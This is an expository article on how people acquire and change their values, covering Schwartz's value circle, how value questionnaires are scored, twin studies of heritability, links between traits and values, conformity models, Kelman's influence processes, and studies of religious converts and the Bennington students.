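# How People Form and Change Their Values

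## What a value is and how a change in values is measured

In psychology, a person's values are the broad, lasting goals and standards, such as security, equality or independence, that the person uses to judge choices in many different situations. Psychologists and philosophers both study how people acquire their values and what changes them later. Psychologists have supplied most of the measurements, while philosophers ask whether anyone can have good reasons for valuing one thing above another.

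A woman who has eaten meat all her life may appear to stop at thirty for several reasons. She may have read that pigs feel more than she had supposed, in which case a belief has changed and she has applied an old concern to a new fact. She may have gone off meat after a bout of food poisoning, which is a change of attitude. She may now give animal welfare more weight than she did against pleasure, habit and the Sunday roast at her parents' house, which would be a change in her values. Or she may have changed only what she eats in company, ordering vegetarian food with her new vegetarian friends but still eating meat at home.

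The friends see only that she eats lentils, so they cannot tell these cases apart, but we should expect different things of her in each. If her values have changed, she will probably also reconsider leather shoes, cosmetics tested on rabbits and perhaps her vote. If only her belief about pigs has changed, she would eat pork again if someone convinced her that the belief was wrong. Food poisoning gives her no reason to object to what other people eat, and she might stop eating lentils if she moved to another town.

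### Value, attitude, norm and trait

Most research on values now uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter for the European Social Survey from the early 2000s, gives six features of values on which theorists had gradually come to agree. Values are beliefs tied to feeling. They concern desirable goals, they apply across situations, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. People also rank their values by importance, and this ranking guides what they do, since almost any act serves some values and works against others. In Schwartz's example, a person who goes to church may express tradition and security but give up some pleasure and independence.

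The ranking matters most for the study of change. Nearly everyone will agree that the welfare of animals is a good thing. The vegetarian differs in what she will give up for it. On this definition a change in values is usually a change in the order of priorities, and only rarely the arrival of a value that the person did not hold at all. (Schwartz classes values as a kind of belief. It is clearer, when the two may change separately, to keep "belief" for views about matters of fact.)

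An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as a policy, a group or eating meat. A norm belongs to a group. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, defines norms as rules about accepted behaviour that support a society's underlying values (glossary entry *norms*). A person can follow the norm of a vegetarian household without sharing the value behind it, as the woman with the bacon does.

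The last related concept is the personality trait, a lasting tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way. The same word often names both a trait and a value. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, give the example of kindness. Someone with the trait tends to be kind, while someone with the value finds it important to be kind. The two often go together, but an irritable man may value kindness highly and still be unkind every day.

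### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups.

| Value | What the person wants | Place on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and choose independently, to create and explore | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
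| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking their expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
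| Benevolence | The good of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of the values around the circle, so the last row is next to the first. Openness to change is opposite conservation on one axis, and self-enhancement (getting ahead) is opposite self-transcendence (looking beyond oneself) on the other. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same act tends to serve both, as when a promotion brings success and authority. Opposite values conflict, as when working long hours for that promotion leaves less time for a sick friend.

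The evidence for the circle comes from a statistical method that draws a map of people's answers. It places two values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly, and far apart if they tend to rate the other low. Schwartz reports that maps from 210 samples in 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, support both the ten values and their order. The fit is not perfect everywhere. *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, a German study of twins and their parents by Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, found much the same circle in children aged seven to eleven as in adults, except that hedonism fell in the wrong place.

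It is harder to settle whether ten is the right number. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the list had missed, and all of them fitted into the existing ten values, though Schwartz grants that no test can prove a list complete. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested its questionnaire on 53,472 people and measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups. The maps show only how answers differ from person to person, though people usually take them to show conflict within each person. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience conflict along the two axes, but inferring this from the maps takes a further step.

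### How a questionnaire scores values

The Portrait Values Questionnaire, one of the main instruments built on the theory, measures values indirectly. Respondents read short descriptions of other people ("It's very important to him to help the people around him") and say how much each person is like them, choosing from six answers scored from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The full version has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey uses 21. A respondent's score for a value is the average of their answers to the two or more portraits that describe it.

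Researchers commonly correct for the fact that some people tick high boxes for almost everything by subtracting each person's average across all the portraits, a step called centring. Someone who scores 5.5 on benevolence with an overall average of 4.5 gets a centred score of +1.0, while someone with the same score and an overall average of 5.3 gets only +0.2. Centring suits a theory about priorities, but it can hide some changes. Because centred scores balance around zero, a rise in one value has to show up as a fall somewhere else, and a person who came to care more about everything would look unchanged.

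The German family study gives real numbers, and they also serve to explain the effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person lies from the average). On benevolence, mothers averaged 4.61 and fathers 4.49, with a spread of about 0.62:

d = (4.61 − 4.49) / 0.62 ≈ 0.19

Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, a mother picked at random would outscore a father picked at random about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups didn't differ. Fathers scored higher on power, 3.03 to 2.43. Here d is about 0.64, so a random father would outscore a random mother about 67 times in 100.

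Those are raw scores, and the fathers gave higher ratings overall. After Kandler and colleagues centred the scores, the mothers' lead on benevolence grew to a d of about 0.44, and the fathers' lead on power shrank slightly, to about 0.58. The same answers can therefore show a small or a medium difference depending on whether the scores are centred, which a reader of the headline result may never notice.

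### Two kinds of change

Researchers who question the same people twice can look for change in two ways. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their places relative to one another. Researchers express it as a correlation, where 1 means that everybody kept their place and 0 means that the first scores don't help predict the second. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the average of the whole group. Either can change without the other. If every adult in a country scored exactly one point higher on caring about animals, the average would rise but the correlation would stay at 1. If half the adults rose by a point and the other half fell by a point, the average would stay the same even though many people had changed places.

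Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. The correlation between people's answers in one wave and the next, one to three years later, averaged 0.53, and over the whole twelve years it was 0.44. Lake and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.55 over two years among 2,875 Australians. They measured care for animals separately, and it was the most stable of their twenty values, at 0.75. Vegetarians whose values on this point have really changed may therefore be less common than they seem.

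A correlation of 0.55 over two years can make people's values look less stable than they are, because answers vary even when values haven't changed. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 when people answer again after six weeks, and 0.56 after one to two years. If hardly anyone's values change in six weeks, 0.75 is about the highest correlation such a questionnaire can show. Dividing 0.56 by 0.75 then suggests a true stability of around 0.75 over one to two years. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it gives an idea of how much of the apparent change may be noise.

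Mean-level change is hard to infer from surveys taken at a single time. In such surveys, older people put more weight on tradition and security than younger people do. Smallenbroek and Stanciu point out that researchers who assume adult values are stable attribute these gaps to differences between generations, while those who assume values develop throughout life attribute them to ageing. Only studies that follow the same people over many years can begin to separate the two explanations.

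### What people say, what they do, and what surveys ask

All these figures come from self-reports, and Schwartz takes seriously the concern that people may claim to hold values that don't motivate them. Studies from Finland and Israel provide some evidence against this, since people who tended to present themselves in a flattering light were no more likely than others to rate values as important. Observing how people behave is a better way to address the concern.

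In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes an experiment in which 90 participants in Israel filled in a values questionnaire and then divided money with an anonymous member of their group. To cooperate, participants had to give up a little of what they could have kept so that the other person received the most. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In the other three groups, including the one that rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did. This is good evidence that people's answers to the questionnaire are related to how they act, and it fits the idea that the balance between opposed values guides conduct. But the sample was small and split four ways, and the experiment cannot show that the values caused the choice. The links are often weaker outside the laboratory. In a South African sample of 3,210 people, no value had a correlation with alcohol use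 stronger than 0.18.

Observed behaviour can also misrepresent a person's values. Someone who watched the vegetarian at lunch with her friends would misjudge her values, though her answers to a private questionnaire might reflect them accurately. Good evidence comes from behaviour that nobody rewards or checks, which researchers seldom get to see.

Most studies ask about attitudes rather than measuring values or behaviour. Schwartz says this is because survey researchers long lacked a general theory of values and an instrument based on one, so they asked about religion, politics, morality or work and tried to infer the underlying values. Doing that properly takes many questions, and surveys rarely have room for them.

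Inferring values from attitudes is risky because several values can lie behind one attitude. A person who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may value tolerance, or may belong to an intolerant fringe that fears the government. Attitudes also change with circumstances. A four-question test by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists", who put self-expression and quality of life first. When researchers replaced one of the test's goals, fighting rising prices, with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. Which wording produced more materialists depended on whether the country was suffering from unemployment or inflation.

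If people think worse of meat after reading an essay, the essay has changed an attitude. It may have done this by changing a value, but a new belief about farms or a passing mood of disgust would produce the same answers. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask about other issues that the same value affects, and ask again months later.

### Four views of where values come from

Two terms from the study of learning are needed as well. A training signal is any feedback that changes how a learner, human or machine, will act later, such as a frown, an exam mark or a burnt tongue. A reward is a training signal that strengthens whatever led up to it. (In the theory of reward learning the word "value" has a technical sense, the amount of future reward that a learner can expect from a given situation, and this is not what Schwartz means by it.)

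Psychologists and philosophers have given four main accounts of how a person comes to hold values. The first is that values grow out of inherited temperament, since people differ from early on, partly for genetic reasons, in how fearful, sympathetic or restless they are. The second is that people adopt the values of their parents, friends and surrounding culture, and come to feel that these values are their own. The third is that people form values in response to reasons, so the woman who stopped eating meat may have done so because she saw that an argument was sound. The fourth is that people develop values through reward over a lifetime. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggests that values are concepts covering the kinds of situation in which a person has been rewarded before, which the person then comes to value for their own sake.

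## The view that values grow out of inherited temperament

On this view, the woman who gave up meat was probably a tender-hearted child, the kind who cries over a dead bird. Children are born with different leanings, not with specific beliefs about things like animal welfare, and their culture supplies the goals these leanings turn into. In another century, the same girl might have become a nursing nun instead of a vegetarian.

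In *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi describe a model in which traits are basic tendencies with a biological root, and values are among the adaptations people develop as these tendencies interact with their culture and life events. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) give the example of stimulation in *Values in Middle Childhood*: people who differ biologically in their need for arousal may come to differ in how much they value excitement.

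Kandler and colleagues connect the idea to Schwartz's circle. They suggest that everyone inherits two conflicts, one between getting along with others and getting ahead of them, and one between the urge to grow and the need for safety. These conflicts would underlie the circle's two axes, and people's values would differ partly because they inherit the motives in different strengths. This would help explain why the circle looks much the same across countries, and why Uzefovsky and colleagues found it in seven-year-olds.

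If this view is right, people who share more genes should have more similar values, even among people raised in similar homes. People's values should also correlate with their personality traits.

### How researchers use twins to separate genes from upbringing

Parents and children tend to hold similar values, but this proves little about inheritance, because parents give their children both their genes and a home. Researchers compare twins to separate the two. Identical twins have the same DNA sequence, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together with the same parents. If identical twins hold more similar values than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

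Researchers divide the differences between people in a population into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability, written h², is the share associated with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², is the share that comes from non-genetic influences that make siblings raised together more alike, such as the family's religion. The unshared environment, e², is everything else, including different friends, different accidents and measurement errors.

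Identical twins have the first two shares fully in common. Fraternal twins have the second in common but only half of the first. The correlations within identical (MZ, for monozygotic) and fraternal (DZ, for dizygotic) pairs should therefore be:

rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½h². Doubling that gives the heritability, and the other shares follow:

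h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

If identical twins correlate at 0.45 on benevolence and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. The shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.25) − 0.45 = 0.05 of the variance, and the unshared environment accounts for the remaining 0.55.

Part of the 0.55 attributed to experiences the twins did not share is measurement error. If people's answers six weeks apart correlate at only 0.75, about a quarter of the variation between people is error, all of which is included in the 0.55. Unshared experiences would then account for about 0.30 of the total variation, and the heritability of the stable part of people's answers would be 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53.

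Chance also affects heritability estimates. In a study with 135 pairs each of identical and fraternal twins, about the size of several studies of values, an estimate of 0.40 has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 in either direction.

The formula can give impossible results with real data. In *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011) had Canadian twins rank 36 values by importance. On prosocial values, identical twins correlated at 0.68 and fraternal twins at 0.06, so the formula gives a heritability of 1.24, which would mean that genes account for 124% of the differences between people. Researchers avoid this by fitting statistical models that keep every share between 0 and 1, and Schermer and colleagues' estimate was 0.63. The very low fraternal correlation may be due to chance, since there were only about 50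 same-sex fraternal pairs. It may also mean that some genes have an effect only in combination, in which case the assumption that genetic effects add up would be wrong. This would lower the fraternal correlation because fraternal twins share few of these combinations, while identical twins share them all.

The method's best-known assumption is that the two kinds of twins have equally similar environments. If identical twins have more similar values because they spend more time together or because people treat them more alike, the formula wrongly counts the effect as genetic. Twins who grew up apart provide a partial check. Schermer and colleagues cite a study of such twins in which the heritability of work values ranged from 18% for altruism to 56% for achievement.

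The formula also assumes that people don't choose partners who resemble them. If they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formula counts some of the genetic influence as shared environment. In Kandler and colleagues' study, the parents' values correlated with their partners' at 0.25 for stimulation and 0.24 for security, but at only 0.02 for benevolence. Finally, the formula assumes that genes and environments vary independently, which is plainly false for values.

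### What the twin studies found

Twito and Knafo-Noam's *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ran from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally had a weaker effect. That range makes typical heritability look higher than it is, because it leaves out estimates that weren't significant, and in small studies only large estimates can reach significance.

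Some of the lowest heritability estimates come from an Australian study of 695 young adult twins, summarised by Schermer and colleagues. Using the Portrait Values Questionnaire, it found estimates from 10.8% for power to 38% for conformity, and no genetic influence on achievement. The margin of error excluded zero only for benevolence, tradition and conformity. Figures for single values are unsettled. For achievement, Schermer and colleagues reported 43% in Canada, and Kandler and colleagues reported 47% among German children. The evidence that genes matter for values in general is much stronger than the evidence about any one value.

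The evidence for genetic influence on children's values is mixed. Uzefovsky and colleagues tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, who sorted cartoons of a child doing various things by how important each was to them. Each twin worked separately with a different experimenter. Estimated heritability was 47% for self-enhancement, 31% for conservation and 29% for self-transcendence. The study found no genetic effect on openness to change, but the shared environment accounted for 19% of the differences in it. Children from religious families rated openness lower, and children of more educated mothers rated it higher.

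Uzefovsky and colleagues think that genes may affect openness only later, when children have more say in how they live. A study they cite offers some support, since it found that the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, studied slightly older German children, aged seven to eleven, and did find a genetic effect on the axis from openness to conservation. But the Israeli result may also be a fluke. Openness and conservation are opposite ends of one axis, so it would be strange if genes affected one and not the other. The sample was also small, with only 62 pairs of identical twins.

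Studies of twins alone can't show how much parents pass on through upbringing, so Kandler and colleagues added 388 mothers and 249 fathers to their sample of 399 twin pairs. Parents and children share half their genes, so if self-direction has a heritability of 0.39, genes alone should produce a parent-child correlation of about 0.20. The actual correlations were between 0.13 and 0.23, which leaves little for upbringing to explain.

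| Source of the differences between children | Share | Share after correcting for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Parents' values, apart from genes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Other environments that twins share | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Environments that twins do not share | 0.65 | 0.50 |

(The small remainder comes from the overlap between parents' genes and the homes they provide.) This is the best evidence for the inheritance view, because it explains the resemblance between parents and children with almost no role for upbringing. But the result for security counts against the view. Kandler and colleagues' preferred model included no genetic share for that value, even though a fearful child who grows up to want safety is perhaps the most natural example of temperament becoming a value.

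Researchers have also applied the method to positions that philosophers argue about. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, reports that Timothy Bates gave a test of utilitarian thinking to 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The test, developed by Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, separates impartial concern for everyone's well-being from willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Bates estimated heritability at 58% for impartial concern, 42% for willingness to harm and 52% overall. The two were largely independent genetically, so a person may inherit a leaning towards one without the other. Few of the twins can have worked out a moral theory, so the test is better described as measuring the sentiments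 that make utilitarianism attractive or repellent.

Estimates of how heritable moral concerns are depend heavily on how well researchers measure those concerns. According to moral foundations theory, people's moral judgements rest on at least five basic concerns, such as care and loyalty, and each is partly heritable. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that the only earlier direct test, by Kevin Smith and colleagues, found little evidence of genetic influence. Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, objected that Smith's team had used a measure that was too short and too poor. The objection is fair, because measurement error lowers the correlations for both kinds of twins and so lowers the heritability estimate. Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, then analysed two samples totalling 2,020 people, using a model that extracts what several related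 answers have in common. They estimated the heritability of two broad moral domains at 49% and 66%.

### Which traits go with which values

If temperament turns into values, people's personality traits should predict what they find important. Most research on this uses the Big Five, five broad traits that cover much of how people differ in personality. Parks-Leduc and colleagues combined 60 studies that measured both these traits and Schwartz's values. The correlations below are corrected for unreliable measurement.

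| Trait | Values that people high in the trait rate higher | Values that they rate lower |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience (curiosity, imagination) | Self-direction 0.52, stimulation 0.36, universalism 0.33 | Tradition −0.31, conformity −0.27, security −0.24 |
| Agreeableness (warmth, cooperation) | Benevolence 0.61, universalism 0.39, conformity 0.26, tradition 0.22 | Power −0.42 |
| Extraversion (energy, assertiveness) | Stimulation 0.36, power 0.31, achievement 0.31, hedonism 0.20 | None |
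| Conscientiousness (order, self-control) | Security 0.37, conformity 0.27, achievement 0.17 | None |
| Emotional stability (calm, low distress) | None | None |

The pattern makes sense, but most of the links are weak. Only two of the fifty possible correlations exceed 0.5 after the correction, and the strongest, between agreeableness and benevolence, is 0.45 without it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. Agreeableness therefore accounts for about 20% of the variation in benevolence before the correction and 37% after it. For conscientiousness and achievement, the corrected figure is 3%.

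Some of the overlap between values and traits comes from the questionnaires. One item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes someone who finds secure surroundings important and avoids anything that might endanger her. The second part describes behaviour, so it sounds like a trait. Parks-Leduc and colleagues found that most of the links they had predicted were stronger with this questionnaire than with one that asks directly about values.

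The bottom row of the table is a problem for the temperament view. Emotional stability is the trait most related to feeling, but it has no reliable link with any value, not even security. Parks-Leduc and colleagues argue that this is because values are a matter of thought, and so are linked most strongly to the traits that involve the most thinking, above all openness. But if values start from the feelings of small children, we would expect them to have strong links with the emotional traits.

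Narrower traits predict values better. Schermer and colleagues found that harm avoidance, the tendency to avoid danger, correlated with valuing security at 0.24. They also calculated genetic correlations, which show how far the same genetic differences influence two measures. The genetic correlation was 0.35 between harm avoidance and security, and 0.69 between the trait of autonomy and the value of self-direction. Of the 63 pairs of traits and values that correlated significantly, 35 also had a significant genetic correlation. Some of the genes that influence personality therefore seem to influence values too.

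Parks-Leduc and colleagues point out that a value can also produce a trait. A girl who thinks it important to look after her younger brothers will do so again and again, until caring for others is one of her traits. Correlations from a single point in time therefore don't establish whether the trait or the value came first.

If culture influences which values a temperament leads to, the links between traits and values should vary between countries. Parks-Leduc and colleagues expected these links to be stronger in individualistic countries, where people have more freedom to choose values that suit them. They found no consistent difference across 13 countries, though they had too few studies to be sure. *Motivational Basis of Personality Traits*, a second meta-analysis covering 9,935 people in 14 countries, found that the links varied with conditions such as scarce resources and restrictive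 institutions.

### What heritability does and does not show

Heritability describes the differences between people in one population at one time, so a heritability of 40% does not mean that 40% of a person's kindness comes from her genes. It also changes when people's circumstances do. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation in a value and environmental differences contribute 6, so heritability is 40%. If schools and families became more alike and the environmental part fell to 3 units, heritability would rise to 4/7, or 57%, although nobody's genes had changed. High heritability may therefore be a sign that people in a society live in similar conditions.

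It also doesn't explain the average ratings. Twin studies rely on correlations, so they cannot detect an influence that raises every child's score equally. In Kandler and colleagues' study, parents rated benevolence highest on average and children rated it second, just behind hedonism, while both rated power lowest. Kandler and colleagues think parents may teach children to put benevolence high and power low because a society needs this to function. If nearly all parents do this, they could have a large effect on what children value even though they account for 1% of the differences in children's values.

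A heritable value can still change. The Dutch adults who answered the same questions twelve years apart had the same genes both times, but their answers correlated at only 0.44. Some of the difference is noise, but genes clearly don't keep people's values from changing.

One objection is that genes may work through other people. Uzefovsky and colleagues describe a naturally curious girl. As she gets older, she has more freedom to explore, and her parents, teachers and friends may encourage her curiosity, which leads her to value independence more. An identical twin would draw similar encouragement, so a twin study would count its effect as genetic. In a school that punished questions, the same genes might have little effect on her values, or the opposite effect. Adults also choose surroundings that suit them. In an example from Kandler and colleagues, parents with little openness to change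 may settle among conservative people, so their children get conservative company as well as their parents' genes.

The contrast between inheritance and upbringing is therefore partly artificial. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (2020) lists parents' influence on children, children's influence on parents, common genes and overlapping environments as reasons parents and children hold similar values, and treats them as dependent on one another. Defenders of the temperament view can accept this and still say that the process begins with the child's own leanings, but they then have to grant that much of a person's values is formed by what happens after that.

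People who hold this view have more trouble explaining the large share of differences that comes from neither genes nor the shared home. Identical twins in Kandler and colleagues' study correlated at between 0.19 and 0.50 on the eight values, despite having the same genes and parents. Even after correcting for measurement error, about half of the differences between children came from environments that twins do not share. Kandler and colleagues suggest that these include separate friends, events that happen to only one twin, and different interpretations of the same parent. For example, when a father praises hard work, one sister may take it as encouragement while the other hears a complaint about her marks.

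## The view that values are taken over from other people

On the view that people take over their values from others, much of the difference between people's values comes from the company they keep. Even two sisters who grow up in the same house make different friends outside it. If a woman gives up meat at thirty after making friends who have done the same, this view holds that she does so largely because of them. She can give an argument about pigs, but she heard it from her friends and listened because she liked them.

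The main support for this view is how well we can guess people's values from where they grew up. A girl from a Jain family in Gujarat will very probably think it wrong to kill animals for food, years before she can say why. If she had grown up on a cattle ranch in Texas, she very probably would not. Few people in either place have compared the two ways of life and picked one, and it is hard to see how they could. Nobody lives long enough to test whether a community does better by putting loyalty above independence, whereas copying the neighbours takes almost no effort. Even people who reject the values of their childhood usually join others who have already rejected them.

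### Whom people copy

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They argue that natural selection favoured people who learned from others, provided they were choosy about whom they learned from. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich later extended the theory.

Learners can sensibly follow the majority, because if many people have each learned a little about how to live in a place, the most common practice combines what they know. They can also follow people with prestige, meaning those whom others already watch and defer to. A learner can rarely tell which of an admired person's habits led to the success, so it makes sense to copy many of them, and learners pick up values along with skills. A junior surgeon may adopt her consultant's way of tying knots and also his belief that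 work comes before family. Learners also favour people who resemble them in sex, age or dialect, since what suits those people is more likely to suit the learner.

Boyd and Richerson's model of following the majority is simple enough to work through. Suppose that a share p of a population thinks it wrong to eat meat and everyone else disagrees. Each newcomer looks at three people picked at random. If she then copied one of the three at random, she would adopt the view two times in three when two of them held it, and one time in three when one did. The share would stay at p for ever. A conformist leans further towards the majority of her three. Her chance of adopting the view is (2 + D)/3 when two hold it and (1 − D)/3 when one does, where D runs from 0 (no conformity) to 1 (she always sides with the majority). Adding up the cases gives the share in the next round:

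p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2 + D)/3 + 3p(1 − p)²(1 − D)/3

This simplifies to:

p' = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With p = 0.6 and D = 0.3, the new share is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.6144. After ten rounds the majority has grown from 60% to 83%, and after fifteen to 94%. The last factor, 2p − 1, is negative when p is below one half, so minorities shrink at the same rate as majorities grow. Two villages that start at 55% and 45% will therefore diverge until each is nearly uniform, which is roughly the pattern of Gujarat and Texas.

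Conformity also cannot be the only process. In the model, a new view held by 5% of people would fall to 3.7% after one round, yet opposition to slavery spread from a small minority. To spread, such a view needs prestigious supporters, good arguments, or a place where its holders are the majority. The fact that most people hold the majority view does not prove conformity, because people who copied a random neighbour would mostly end up with it too. People are conformist only if they adopt the common view more often than its share alone would predict.

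### Compliance, identification and internalisation

The formula includes everyone who takes up a view, whether they believe in it or only go along with it. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied this difference from the 1950s onward. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) distinguishes three ways one person accepts influence from another.

| Process | Why the person accepts the influence | What gives the other person power | When the change shows |
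|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | Control over things the person wants | When the other can observe it, directly or indirectly |
| Identification | To keep up a relationship that is part of who the person is | Attractiveness | When the relationship is on the person's mind |
| Internalisation | Because the new view or conduct fits the person's own values | Credibility | Whenever those values bear on the matter |

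If the woman is complying, she will eat bacon at home. If she identifies with her friends, she will order lentils even on a business trip, as long as she thinks of herself as one of them, but she may lapse if they fall out. If she has internalised their view, she will keep to it after the friendship ends and apply it to things they never discussed, such as leather shoes. Watching her when she is alone therefore rules out only compliance. To tell identification from internalisation, a researcher has to see what she does once the friends no longer matter to her.

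Kelman tested the scheme in an experiment published in 1958. Black first-year college students heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the interview, the speaker came across as controlling rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires, the first with the speaker in mind and able to see the answers, the second with the speaker in mind but unable to see them, and the third with the speaker neither in mind nor able to see them. Students who had heard the speaker who seemed to control rewards showed a change only when the speaker could see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it only while the speaker was on their minds, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

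This supports the distinction well, though it concerns attitudes to only one issue after one recording. Kelman's internalisation also presupposes values, which the copying view is meant to explain. A person internalises a new view because it fits values she already has, so the process can spread and refine her values but cannot give her the first ones. To explain those, a defender of the copying view has to appeal to identification in childhood, or to compliance that turns into conviction.

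### Converts and their friends

Outside the laboratory, friends tend to hold similar values, but they would do so even if nobody copied anybody, because people choose friends who resemble them, a tendency sociologists call homophily. To show that companions change a person's values, researchers have to observe the change happening after the people come together, and preferably study people who did not choose their companions.

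Religious conversion meets at most the first condition. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) observed a small group on the American West Coast from early 1962 to mid-1963. Its members expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. By the end of the study the group had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15. A missionary from Korea first won over a housewife, then two of her neighbours, then one neighbour's husband, then his workmate. Later converts also came through friends, or made friends with members before they believed. Several felt strongly attached to the group while still doubting its doctrine. Lofland and Stark concluded that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends."

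One case in the study shows the same thing in reverse. A newly married student was drawing close to the group, but his wife could not accept his involvement. He gave up the group in tears, saying that its message was probably true. He stopped believing it only months later.

Friendship alone was not enough, however. Lofland and Stark list seven conditions for full conversion. The early ones concern the converts themselves, who were under strain and already looking for a religious answer, though friends may have determined which answer they found.

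Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies of religious groups, including this one. Bonds with members mattered in eight. They report that intensive contact or involvement mattered in all ten, although their tally lists no evidence of this for the Mormons. They warn that most of the studies rely on converts' later accounts, and that converts had reason to retell their lives as a story of being lost and found. They also caution against equating joining a group with coming to believe in it.

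The conversion studies also mostly leave out people who had friends in a group but never joined. Greil and Rudy cite one study that included some non-joiners, which found that among people who tried out the Unification Church, those who didn't join had more ties outside it than those who did. This fits the idea that friends inside and outside a group each influence a person towards their own views, but people with few outside ties may also differ in other ways. All of these people chose whether to keep going back, so the conversion studies cannot rule out homophily.

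### The Bennington women

In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont whose students came mostly from rich, conservative homes. Mintz reports in *Student Thought Analyzed*, written for the University of Michigan's student newspaper, that Newcomb gave the college's 250 students attitude questionnaires three or four times a year from 1935 to 1939. Most became much more liberal, meaning more in favour of New Deal measures such as public relief. Newcomb writes in his book on the study that 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican, Alf Landon, in the 1936 presidential election, compared with only about 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

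The students also named the five classmates who best represented the college, and the most popular were the most radical. This looks more like the influence of prestige than conformity. A newcomer who followed the majority of her fellow first-years would have stayed Republican, but the students and teachers whom everyone admired were liberal. At Williams and Skidmore, nearby colleges with comparable students, the leaders were more likely to be conservative, and students left only slightly more liberal than they came. The Depression affected the whole country, so this comparison also makes it less likely that the Depression alone changed the Bennington women.

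The change lasted. Converse writes in *Theodore Mead Newcomb* that when Newcomb went back to the women around 1960, their attitudes were impressively stable, and no less stable among those the college had converted. Researchers interviewed the women again in 1984, when they were in their sixties. About three in four preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan, while other college-educated women their age heavily favored Reagan.

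Nobody was marking the women's answers by then, so their liberal views cannot have been mere compliance. They may still have been identification, because Newcomb found that women who stayed liberal tended to have husbands and friends who agreed with them and so continued to support their views.

Seminar notes posted online as *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008) summarise some doubts about Newcomb's study. Conservative women may have dropped out more often, though Newcomb thought this did not explain the result. About 60% of the daughters of conservative families stayed Republican, but that figure presumably includes students who had only just arrived. Liberal views spread almost as much among science and music students as among social science students, which suggests the views did not come mainly from lectures on politics. But the whole faculty was eager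 to teach students about the contemporary world, so some students may have learned about unemployment and drawn their own conclusions. Newcomb, who measured the change, was also organising student political groups.

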